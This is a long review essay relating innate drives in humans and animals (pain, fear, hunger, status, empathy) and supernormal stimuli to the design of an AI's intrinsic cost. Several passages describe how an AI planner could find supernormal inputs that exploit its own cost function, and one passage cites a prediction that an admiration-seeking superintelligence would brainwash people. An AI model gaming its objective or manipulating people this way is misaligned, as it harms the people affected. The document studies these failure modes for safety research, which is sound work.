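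On his account, status-seeking is one of several results of the same innate circuit, which makes it rewarding for people to believe that someone they admire is thinking of them with pleasure. Learning then turns this into a desire for credit, a fear of blame, obedience to norms and a taste for prestige, and none of these is merely a means to another. He points to people who defend a principle although they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and to people who care what a cartoon character would think of them. Neither behavior is easy to explain as an attempt to gain high status.

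*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues the opposite, that the genome must have connected the brain's planning to a learned concept of status. It compares status with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men tend to be attracted to visible features associated with fertility, and learning that a particular woman is infertile does not make those features less attractive, so evolution seems to have instilled a liking for the features themselves. Status has no similar list of features, because its markers differ between cultures and subcultures and keep changing, yet people still pursue it.

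Byrnes answers that a boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without seeing any connection between the two wishes. But the boy need not be able to put the concept of prestige into words. An intuitive sense of it, learned in childhood and connected to his planning system, would also explain why he seeks prestige in such different settings.

Both accounts predict most of what people do, because being liked and having status usually go together. They differ over cases such as a boss whom everyone respects and nobody likes. If people want that position for its own sake, a drive to be liked cannot be the whole explanation. But Byrnes also believes in a drive to feel feared, which could explain why people want the position, and every extra drive makes his theory harder to refute.

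Other critics doubt that the drive for status is innate. Status brings friends, money and protection, so anyone might learn to value it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes replies that people differ greatly in how much they want to be admired, as they do in their sensitivity to pain, whereas nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. One commenter objected that Byrnes counts both the universality of the drive and its variation as evidence for genes. An innate drive can be both universal and variable, as hunger is, but a learned desire could be too. These observations can't settle the matter, and a circuit like the one for isolation in mice would be far better evidence.

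Defenders of the status view concede that it offers engineers limited reassurance. Designers have still failed if they aim at one goal and the machine becomes firmly attached to a related one. Status would be an especially bad substitute for care. Byrnes expects that a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

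## Case reports of missing or altered drives

Researchers can silence hunger neurons in a mouse but not in a person, so human evidence comes from mutations, strokes and rare diseases that remove or distort one signal and spare most of the mind. Such patients are few, and the damage is seldom limited to that signal. But unlike mice, they understand explanations. A parent can tell a child who feels no pain that boiling water is dangerous, so these cases come close to testing whether knowledge can replace a missing innate signal in a capable learner.

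### Children who feel no pain

Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers then studied six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure. They noticed a thumbnail pressed hard into a fingertip but did not find it unpleasant. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal.

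Each family had a different mutation in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel found in pain-sensing neurons. In cultured cells, the normal channel carried a peak current of 373 picoamperes per picofarad. The mutated versions carried 5 or 6, which was indistinguishable from the 3 measured in cells without the channel. The cause is unusually clear for a human case. The children were missing pain signals but showed no sign of a learning impairment.

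All six children had bitten their lips or tongues badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered late, when a child limped or stopped using an arm. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three girls from a Bedouin family, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had burns, missing toes and similar mouth injuries, and who had pulled out their own teeth.

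The older children in the Pakistani families had learned what hurts other people, well enough to pretend to be in pain after a football tackle. It is unclear how much this knowledge protected them, because Cox and colleagues did not test the effects of teaching. They note that people with related disorders often fail to learn to avoid serious risks, and count the boy as an example. Yet he presumably knew that knives injure people, since his performance depended on it.

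The injuries suggest where teaching can help. It comes too late for a baby who is chewing its tongue, but it could well keep an older child away from a stove. However, a child who feels no pain can learn about fractures and still not know that her own leg is broken. Similarly, a robot whose critic was trained on films of collisions might avoid stairs, but that training would not enable it to detect a crack in its own axle.

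The surgeon Paul Brand tried to replace the missing pain signal in people with leprosy, which can destroy the nerves that carry it. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, he recalls fitting patients with pressure sensors that set off a warning sound or light. Patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish a job. His team then used electric shocks, and patients switched the device off before doing something that would trigger it. Brand concluded that the signal had to be unpleasant and beyond the patient's control, which is close to what LeCun requires of the intrinsic cost. The equipment was crude, though, and a better device might have annoyed its users less.

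The SCN9A cases are also somewhat harder to interpret than they first seemed. According to *Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*, researchers have reported more than 30 mutations that disable the channel, and patients often have no sense of smell either. Someone who cannot smell smoke may have an accident that has nothing to do with pain.

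### Pain that does not trouble the patient

People with pain asymbolia still feel the sensation of pain but are not distressed by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp from blunt all over her body, but she barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to get away. She also injured herself. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases since then at about 30. Schilder had described eleven of them by 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, a German review that suggests doctors may overlook the condition.

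In the best-known modern report, from 1988, Berthier and colleagues examined six stroke patients. All six could recognise pain, but they did not pull away from its source, and they showed no emotion or the wrong one. They seemed unconcerned about this and, as *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* recounts, unable to learn to protect themselves.

LeCun's equations have a simple counterpart. Let d be the severity of an injury in the latent state and let the pain term be

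IC(s) = ud

Children with the SCN9A mutations have d = 0 whatever happens to them. The asymbolic patient has the right value of d but behaves as if u were 0, so knowing that one is injured evidently does not supply the motive to act. In both cases the cost is 0, and a critic trained on that cost would have nothing to learn from, which fits the patients' failure to learn protective behaviour.

That reading may be too simple for the stroke patients, because they also failed to react to threatening gestures, which involve no pain signal, and five did not react to verbal threats. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that such patients have stopped caring about their bodies in general. If so, the damage affects something broader than one cost term. Schilder and Stengel's patient also had trouble understanding language, which limits what her answers can show.

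There is decent evidence that the brain can separate detecting an injury from minding it, but researchers still disagree about which part of the brain makes pain distressing, and so about where damage causes asymbolia. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that sense injury from those that produce emotion. But the strokes in the 1988 report often extended into neighbouring regions, and *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that no later study has reproduced asymbolia from insula damage. The patient in that study had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides, yet pain still distressed him. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, nevertheless links asymbolia to insula lesions in some cases,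 and reports that damage to the anterior cingulate can make pain less unpleasant without impairing its detection.

### A woman who asked to touch the snakes

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure on each side of the brain. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed both amygdalas in a woman known as S.M., who had normal intelligence, memory and language.

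S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, where she went straight to the snakes. She held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch one of the larger ones, though an employee kept warning her that they could bite. The researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious. In a haunted house, she led the group and frightened one of the actors by poking him in the head.

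She understood fear well enough to say that most people would find the horror films in the study scary. Over three months she filled in an electronic diary 156 times, and she reported anger, sadness, happiness and other emotions at ordinary intensities. She always gave the lowest rating to only six of the diary's 50 emotion words: afraid, nervous, scared, fearful, guilty and ashamed.

Muggers had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she had nearly died from domestic violence. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, which must explain part of this. But Feinstein and colleagues also found that she was poor at noticing threats and at learning to avoid dangerous situations. Earlier laboratory tests had shown that she was severely impaired at fear conditioning, in which a person learns that a harmless cue predicts something unpleasant.

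### One breath of carbon dioxide

Breathing air rich in carbon dioxide makes people feel they are suffocating. In mice, the amygdala detects the gas and helps produce fear, so the researchers expected S.M., who has damage to both amygdalae, to stay calm. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which she took one deep breath of a mixture containing 35% carbon dioxide. She cried for help fourteen seconds later, according to Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation*, and afterwards she said she was surprised, because "usually nothing happens to me".

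Two other women with the same disease, the identical twins A.M. and B.G., panicked too. All three said the feeling was new to them. They panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but not when they breathed ordinary air (Jarrett, 2013, *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*).

Carbon dioxide acts on many parts of the body and brain, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) gave the twins a different trigger in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*. They injected isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and makes people feel breathless.

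| | Carbon dioxide | Isoproterenol |
|---|---|---|
| S.M. | Panicked | Not tested |
| B.G. | Panicked | Panicked |
| A.M. | Panicked | Anxious, no panic attack |
| Healthy volunteers | 3 of 12 panicked | 4 of 15 panicked |

B.G. rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10 after the injection. A.M. rated hers at 0, although every healthy volunteer given the same dose felt some breathlessness. Perhaps A.M. did not panic because the signal of suffocation never reached her, but with one person in each group this is only a guess.

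In the first experiment, all three patients panicked and most of the volunteers did not, so the researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala restrains panic. The sample is too small to give this much support. If six of the 15 participants had panicked at random, all three patients would have been among them about 4% of the time. Two of the patients were also identical twins, so their responses may not be independent. The second experiment did not clearly show the same difference. The evidence that people can panic without an amygdala is much stronger, because one clear case would be enough to show it.

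### Is the amygdala the intrinsic cost?

If the amygdala were the brain's intrinsic cost, losing it should have removed S.M.'s distress at suffocation along with her fear of snakes. It should probably also have stopped the man with insula and cingulate damage from minding pain. The patients' behaviour is more consistent with the amygdala being the critic, because they still responded to suffocation but had lost the anticipation of it. Some healthy volunteers began to sweat, and their hearts sped up, before they inhaled anything, whereas the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that the patients showed no such fear beforehand. LeCun's own account of emotion attributes fear to the critic and pain to the intrinsic cost, which is hard to reconcile with his choice of the amygdala as the intrinsic cost.

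Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues describe S.M.'s injury as a disconnection between the intact cortical areas that represent snakes and the intact circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus that carry out a fear response. She could say that snakes were dangerous, but knowing this did not make her step back. Byrnes counts the amygdala among the learning regions, and this description closely fits the loss of a Thought Assessor in his model. It also fits an agent with a good world model and a working intrinsic cost but no connection between them.

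Byrnes's classification does not fit all the evidence either. In Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux said that the brain has different systems for different kinds of threat, and some of them seem to include innate circuits in the amygdala. Neurons in the basolateral amygdala detect carbon dioxide directly, though *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that they are about ten times less sensitive than the main detector in the brainstem. The same review describes the medial amygdala as relaying information about smells to parts of the hypothalamus involved in reproduction and defence.

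The unlearned reactions of mice to odours are more direct evidence. When Root and colleagues (2014) silenced the input from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala, the mice stopped avoiding the smell of a predator. Byrnes suggests in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that the steering subsystem gets smells through a separate, little-known pathway. Such a pathway may exist, but the mice evidently needed the amygdala as well.

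The amygdala is a group of neighbouring structures and probably contains both kinds of circuit. For LeCun's comparison, the hypothalamus and brainstem are better candidates for the intrinsic cost, and much of the amygdala looks more like the critic. S.M.'s calm around snakes doesn't show whether people are innately sensitive to them, because a lesion would interrupt both learned and innate fear if both pass through the amygdala. She had also felt fear as a child, before the disease took hold, so she may have learned some of her ideas about danger while her amygdala still worked.

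### Hunger that a meal does not end

People with Prader–Willi syndrome have the opposite problem from the children without pain, because their hunger signal does not stop. The syndrome arises when genes that are normally active only on the father's copy of chromosome 15 are missing or silent. Affected babies are floppy and feed poorly. Some years later they become intensely interested in food, and many will eat until somebody stops them. They may take food from bins or eat it frozen. Some have died from choking or a ruptured stomach.

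When Holland and colleagues (1993) gave people with the syndrome free access to food, they ate much more than other participants before they felt full, and they were hungry again sooner. A greater need for calories cannot explain this, since their bodies use less energy than usual.

Many people with the syndrome can explain why overeating is bad for them, and some ask their families to lock the kitchen. Locks and fixed mealtimes work better than reminders. But most also have some intellectual disability, and the missing genes affect much else in the brain, so poor self-control, and not only hunger, could account for part of the behaviour.

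The hunger circuit itself seems to be involved. Bochukova and colleagues (2018) examined hypothalamic tissue from a few people who had died with the syndrome and found raised activity in some of the genes that fasting switches on in the AgRP neurons of mice. In March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved diazoxide choline for this kind of hunger. The drug probably reduces the output of AgRP neurons. In one trial, patients taking the drug became hungrier after researchers switched them to a placebo.

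Congenital leptin deficiency is rarer and makes a clearer comparison. Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that tells the hypothalamus how much energy the body has stored. Children with mutations in the leptin gene are extremely hungry and become severely obese. Farooqi and colleagues (1999) gave daily leptin injections to a nine-year-old girl, and she ate less and lost weight. Lessons about nutrition had not achieved this. The injections worked without teaching her anything, by supplying the missing signal that her body had stored energy.

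A robot whose battery gauge always read nearly empty would have the same problem, and a better world model would help it find more chargers without fixing the problem. People with these conditions, like people with chronic pain, apparently cannot stop the signal by choice.

### Psychopathy

None of these conditions removes concern for other people without affecting anything else. Psychopathy is the usual candidate for such a selective loss. Psychologists use the term for a pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour, which they usually measure with Robert Hare's checklist.

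Blair and colleagues (1997) showed pictures to 18 prisoners with high scores for psychopathy and 18 other prisoners, and measured how much their skin sweated. The high scorers responded less to pictures of people in distress, but about as much as the others to threatening pictures. Many later studies have also found weaker reactions to distress or more difficulty recognising fear in faces, though the size of the effect varies. Byrnes says that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well. He describes them as able to make elaborate plans and answer questions about what was honourable, but with no motive to act on the answers. His account is only anecdotal, but it resembles asymbolia for someone else's pain.

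The evidence is weaker than for SCN9A, partly because of how researchers select participants. Hare's psychopathy checklist has 20 items, each worth 0 to 2 points, and researchers often use a threshold of 30. One item is lack of empathy, so a group chosen for high scores will tend to be unresponsive to others almost by definition. Yet someone could score 0 for both lack of empathy and lack of remorse and still reach 36, so people who meet the threshold may differ in how responsive they are to others.

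No single gene or lesion produces the pattern. Twin studies suggest that callous traits are partly heritable, but many genes probably contribute, and prisoners often have histories of abuse, drug use and head injury that could matter too. Brain scans have not identified a cause either. Deming and colleagues (2022) reviewed the many studies that looked for amygdala abnormalities and found that negative results were common.

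Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully or in rejection. At first, the brain regions that the offenders used for their own actions and feelings responded less than the same regions in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference disappeared. These men may still have a working circuit for sympathy that other people's pain does not automatically activate.

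## Supernormal stimuli in controlled experiments

A drive can respond to the wrong thing even when it is intact. A healthy day-old herring gull chick will peck harder at a striped red stick than at a model of its parent's head. Tests with natural objects are unlikely to reveal a supernormal stimulus like this stick, because the chick's response works well with all of them. Engineers who tested an intrinsic cost only on ordinary scenes would probably miss such stimuli too.

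### A red rod with white rings

Gull chicks beg by pecking at a parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. In a classic study published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked at them.

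Some altered heads, including ones with a long, narrow bill, drew more pecks than the normal one. But Ross-Smith recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009) that the strongest stimulus was a thin, pointed red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it looked nothing like a head.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod exaggerated what a chick sees. A crouching hatchling may first see the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow, and the rod's white rings would add contrast. Ross-Smith tested this idea with 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks from an incubator, on average 23 hours old. She showed each chick the rod, a cardboard head in profile and a cardboard head as seen from below, and found little support for the idea. The idea also doesn't explain why chicks of species without a red spot respond supernormally.

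Ross-Smith found somewhat better evidence that the rod resembles food. Young gull chicks eat many worms and small fish, some of which are thin, reddish and ringed, and her chicks chose food items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. In an earlier study by Conover and Miller, chicks peeped at models that looked like real heads but were relatively quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If the chicks took the rod for food, it was not an exaggerated parent. Chicks would peck at both parents and worms, so an experimenter who counted only pecks could not tell which response the rod had triggered. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

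### The red spot and the corrected data

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in Tinbergen's original data, published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked more at a bill with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Textbooks often state instead that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the model with the red spot more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to allow for this.

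An example with invented numbers shows how the extra showings could mislead. Suppose a chick pecks a red patch 10 times at the first showing and one time fewer at each later showing. Over five showings it pecks 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 times, an average of 8. If the chick sees a black patch only once and pecks it 9 times, black looks more attractive, although the chick preferred red at the start.

A correction can be legitimate if readers are told about it. Tinbergen disclosed his at first but left it out of his 1951 and 1953 books. In a later Dutch article, *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, he cited his 1948 account for the claim that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, compared the successive versions with a summary of the data that survives there. His essay found that later accounts misdescribed the experiment's timing, method and outcome, according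 to the abstract reprinted by his former student Machteld (2013). The essay also discusses expectancy bias, the tendency to see or report what one expects. Ten Cate was milder in a news story reposted by *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, where he said that each change was small but together they made the result look neater than it had been.

Tinbergen had a reason to expect a red spot to work better than a black one. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he had just defended the theory that many conspicuous body parts evolved as signals to other members of the species, and a less effective red spot would have been an awkward example.

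Ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it again did not rank first. They then showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen later claimed to have done but never did. Red ranked first, and the order of the other models stayed the same. The chicks' interest in the red patch also fell disproportionately when they saw it more often, so Tinbergen had correctly identified the fault in his method.

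The preference for red therefore seems real, though the original experiment was poor evidence for it. The correction does not affect the separate finding about the striped rod.

### Eggs that beat real eggs

Adult gulls have supernormal preferences too. If an egg lies just outside the nest, a herring gull rolls it back in with its bill. Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen, used this habit to find out what a gull treats as an egg. He decorated about 200 dummies and took them, along with giant and square eggs, to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. His group studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 and had the birds choose between pairs of dummies, according to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999).

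Baerends and Rudolf Drent published the egg results in a monograph. Delius (1984) reviewed *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II* and summarised what made a gull more likely to retrieve a dummy egg.

| Feature | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|
| Size, from half to twice normal length | Rose with size, with a weaker extra preference for the normal size |
| Background colour | Green did best, then brown, yellow, blue and red |
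| Speckles | Better when they were darker, smaller and more numerous |
| Shape | Egg shape did best, but gulls still retrieved cylinders and prisms |

A dummy twice the normal length has eight times the volume of a real egg. The preference for green is also odd because most herring gull eggs have a brownish background.

The features contributed additively. Suppose, in invented units, that a real egg scores 2.0 and that extra size adds 0.5, a green background 0.3 and dense speckles 0.2. A dummy with all three changes scores 3.0. If a prism shape subtracts 0.4, extra size alone more than makes up for it. Baerends's group made a green dummy, 50% larger than normal and densely covered in dark speckles, and it clearly beat real eggs.

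LeCun's intrinsic cost is also a weighted sum, so a scene that scores badly on one social drive can still have a very low total cost if it scores unusually well on the others.

The gulls' preference for size had a limit. Baerends and his colleagues thought that very large dummies also frightened the birds, which would explain the weaker preference for normal eggs. A second drive may have restrained the first, but only because the object happened to trigger both.

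Baerends's group based each test partly on the gull's earlier choices, and Delius thought that they had not explained the rules for this well enough for others to repeat the method. Dummies made to imitate real eggs worked less well than real eggs. Delius found no adequate explanation for this, and real eggs may have some attractive property that the researchers missed. The supernormal dummy beat real eggs despite that disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing.

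### What selection leaves open

Natural selection can shape a response only through its results in situations that an animal's ancestors met. Suppose that a gull's ancestors never found an egg-like object larger than their own eggs, though they often found small pebbles. Let s be an object's size, with 1 for a normal egg, and consider two possible rules for the strength of the response:

A(s) = s

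B(s) = 1 − |1 − s|

| Size | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pebble) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (small egg) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 (normal egg) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 (large dummy) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (giant dummy) | 2 | 0 |

Both rules would have produced the same behaviour in ancestral gulls, so selection could not favour one over the other. Rule A, under which the response keeps rising past the normal egg, may well win because it is simpler to build. Selection would favour rule B only if gulls encountered large dummies or something like them. Human labels similarly leave open how Byrnes's frozen classifier will respond to inputs unlike the labelled examples.

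Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist explored this idea in 1993 with simple neural networks that evolved to recognise signals. The networks could develop preferences for signals they had not met, as a by-product, and these preferences could remain hidden until such a signal appeared. Several observations of young birds fit this account. Hailman showed laughing gull chicks a model of an American herring gull, which has a spot on its bill. The chicks pecked at the spot as well as at the tip, although adult laughing gulls have no spot. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura* (Quine and Cullen, 1964) reports that tern chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip than at a plain red one. Their parents have plain red bills in the breeding season and black tips only in winter.

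The explanation does not predict which exaggerations will work, because both rules fit the ancestral range equally well. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment in which barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, heard the begging calls of cuckoo chicks. The researchers expected the swallows to feed their young more often, but the swallows did not, and males fed their young less. An engineer likewise can't list a detector's supernormal stimuli by imagining natural features made larger or louder.

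Selection may also have favored the preference. Ross-Smith describes cases in which fish may prefer red mates because they search for red food. The gull chick's preference for the rod could have a similar explanation if the rod resembles a worm. The preference would then have been useful for feeding, and would be a mistake only in begging.

### Peak shift

Animals can also learn such preferences. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. In later tests the birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food. Psychologists call this peak shift because the strongest response shifts from the rewarded stimulus in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

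Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar stimuli, and the absence of reward creates an inhibition that spreads in the same way. The animal's response is the difference between them. For a reward at 550 and none at 560, illustrative curves are

E(x) = exp(−(x−550)²/450)

I(x) = 0.5 · exp(−(x−560)²/450)

R(x) = E(x) − I(x)

where x is the wavelength, E the excitation, I the inhibition and R the response.

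| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.411 | 0.068 | 0.343 |
| 540 | 0.801 | 0.206 | 0.595 |
| 545 | 0.946 | 0.303 | 0.643 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 560 (not rewarded) | 0.801 | 0.500 | 0.301 |

The response peaks at about 0.64 near 545 nm, compared with 0.60 at the rewarded wavelength of 550 nm, because inhibition falls by 0.097 between 550 and 545 nm while excitation falls by only 0.054. The curves reproduce the direction of the shift, but the real pigeons shifted about twice as far. The response declines at wavelengths shorter than the peak, so unlike rule A for eggs, this mechanism does not favour unlimited exaggeration.

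According to Ross-Smith, who cites a 2003 review by Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist, some researchers regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same. In both cases, an animal generalises from stimuli that it or its ancestors met to one that neither did. The pebbles in the egg example would correspond to the unrewarded light. Peak shift exaggerates a feature the animal already knows, but an innate bias can also favour a new one, such as a spot on a bill that never had one. Some work combines the two fields, using peak shift to explain why birds that have imprinted on their parents may later prefer mates with exaggerated versions of the parents' features.

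Replacing an innate detector with a trained one therefore does not remove the problem. Suppose engineers train a happiness detector on smiling faces, with neutral faces as negative examples. Its output may be highest for a smile wider than any in the training set, because that smile is even less like a neutral face. This could happen even if every label was correct and the detector classified every training face correctly.

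Negative examples on the other side would help. If the pigeon also went unrewarded at 540, with the same amount of inhibition there, the peak would return to 550. The response at the peak would fall to 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or about 0.20, so the detector would be more accurate but weaker. For smiles, engineers could add distorted or painfully wide ones labelled as not happy. But faces vary in far more ways than lights do, and the engineers would have to think of each direction in which the detector might overshoot.

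### Images evolved for single neurons

Tinbergen and Baerends had to guess which changes to a model might make it more attractive. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used neurons' responses to guide the search. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces, bodies and places.

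1. An image generator, a neural network trained on more than a million photographs, turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The first 40 pictures were grey textures.
2. A monkey looked at a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted how often the neuron fired.
3. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures had produced the most firing. It made 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering the more successful ones.
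4. The generator turned these into the next set of pictures, and the cycle repeated up to 250 times over one to three hours.

The team ran this search 46 times in six monkeys, with a single neuron or small group of neurons guiding each search. Firing in response to the evolved pictures increased significantly in 45 of the searches. In 25 searches, the strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and in 24 of those the response to the evolved picture was stronger.

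One neuron responded more to the faces and torsos of monkeys than to anything else in a set of 2,550 natural images. Three separate searches for images that activate this neuron each produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. These images have some features of a monkey but don't depict one. Searches using other neurons produced shapes that nobody could identify. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images exaggerate the features a neuron is tuned to beyond anything the animal would normally see.

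A full search tried up to 7,510 images, while the natural set for some neurons contained only 108, so some of the search's advantage could come from having more attempts. Choosing the highest of many variable responses also favours images whose responses were high by chance. The team retested the monkey-preferring neuron two days later, showing each image 10 to 12 times, and images from late in the search still produced more firing than the natural ones. They also ran the method on an artificial network trained to classify photographs. For most of the units they tested, an evolved image produced a stronger response than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. In one unit that detected honeycombs, the response was about 1.4 times that to the best photograph.

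Natural images sometimes evoke a stronger response than evolved ones. At one recording site, the best stimulus was a photograph of a caretaker in a mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day. It evoked four more spikes a second than the evolved image, a difference of 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. This neuron's preference must owe a lot to experience, since monkeys did not evolve around people in laboratory gowns. The result supports the lesson of peak shift, because neurons shaped by experience also respond more strongly to some stimuli than to the ones that shaped them.

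The experiment tested detectors rather than drives. A neuron's firing is not a reward, and there is no evidence that the monkeys wanted to see the evolved images. To show that a search can find a supernormal stimulus for a drive, researchers would have to use the activity of neurons that affect motivation to evolve the images, then test whether the animal will work to see them.

### Coming across a stimulus and looking for one

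A gull can choose only among the objects it finds. It cannot make a larger egg, so Baerends had to supply one in the colony. This limit protects animals from most of the errors in their detectors. Suppose one object in 10,000 is supernormal for some drive. An animal that meets 100 objects has about a 1% chance of finding one. An agent that imagines 10,000 different situations before it acts has about a 63% chance, and because it picks the situation with the best score, it will choose the supernormal one if it finds it. Humans are somewhere in between, since they can manufacture strong stimuli, including food.

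These figures assume that the agent searches at random, but a planner can do better. The program in the monkey experiment received only the neuron's firing rate, so it had to rely on trial and error. An agent with LeCun's differentiable cost module could instead calculate which changes would lower its cost. Researchers with access to an artificial network's weights use the same kind of calculation to make images that excite a chosen unit, and LeCun's planner would apply it to the agent's own drives.

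A realistic world model may not keep the search among ordinary situations, where the cost function is reliable. In the monkey experiment, the image generator had learned the statistics of ordinary photographs, yet the search still found unnatural images that excited neurons more than real images did. The agent is further restricted because it must find actions that would bring about the imagined situation. A delivery robot with wheels and a parcel shelf could do little to create a perfect smile, but it could do much more if it had access to a video screen.

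Animals have other protections that a fixed cost would lack unless engineers added them. Large eggs frighten gulls, and chicks lose interest in a model they have seen many times. Experience may also help. Ross-Smith tested wild-reared chicks and found that flat cardboard heads attracted the youngest, but heavier and presumably older chicks pecked less at the cardboard and more at solid models and real heads. She thinks they had probably learned what their parents looked like. In LeCun's agent, the critic could learn that a cardboard head brings no food, but the intrinsic cost would keep giving the cardboard the same score.

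## Innate drives in changed environments: field and human studies

Baerends deliberately brought his giant eggs to the gull colony, but people also put misleading objects in front of animals by accident. National Geographic (2013) published a photograph of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Snapping at small bright things presumably fed the frog's ancestors, and Christmas lights are too recent for natural selection to have changed the habit.

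### What counts as a trap

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) use the term "ecological trap" in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* for cases in which a once-reliable cue leads an animal to settle in a poor habitat. Evolutionary traps are a wider class that can involve any decision, including what to eat or whom to mate with. *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) reviews this class.

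To identify a trap, researchers have to show that animals choose the bad option at least as often as a good one, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less, according to ConservationBytes' *All that glitters is not gold* (2011). Suppose a bird raises four chicks in a meadow but only one in a hayfield that farmers mow early. The hayfield is a trap if half the birds settle there when both are free, but merely a poor habitat if nine in ten settle in the meadow. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out that in the worst cases, animals prefer the option that is worst for them.

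A familiar environment can also become a trap. The hayfield may look as it always did, even though mowing has made it deadly. A robot's smile detector could fail in the same way if people learned to smile at the robot regardless of how they felt. Testing the detector on unusual pictures would not reveal this problem.

### Beetles on beer bottles

In the early 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed large jewel beetles landing on discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they report that the males were trying to mate with the bottles and did not leave unless somebody removed them.

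Why Evolution Is True (2011) reprints their description of a short experiment. They put four of the bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all. A discarded wine bottle of a different brown attracted none.

Males are naturally attracted to a female's shiny yellow-brown wing covers, which have small pits that reflect light. The beer bottles were also shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps around the base that reflected light similarly. Gwynne and Rentz suggested, plausibly, that colour and reflection were the cues, but they did not vary the two separately. They also called the bottles supernormal without offering males a choice between a bottle and a real female.

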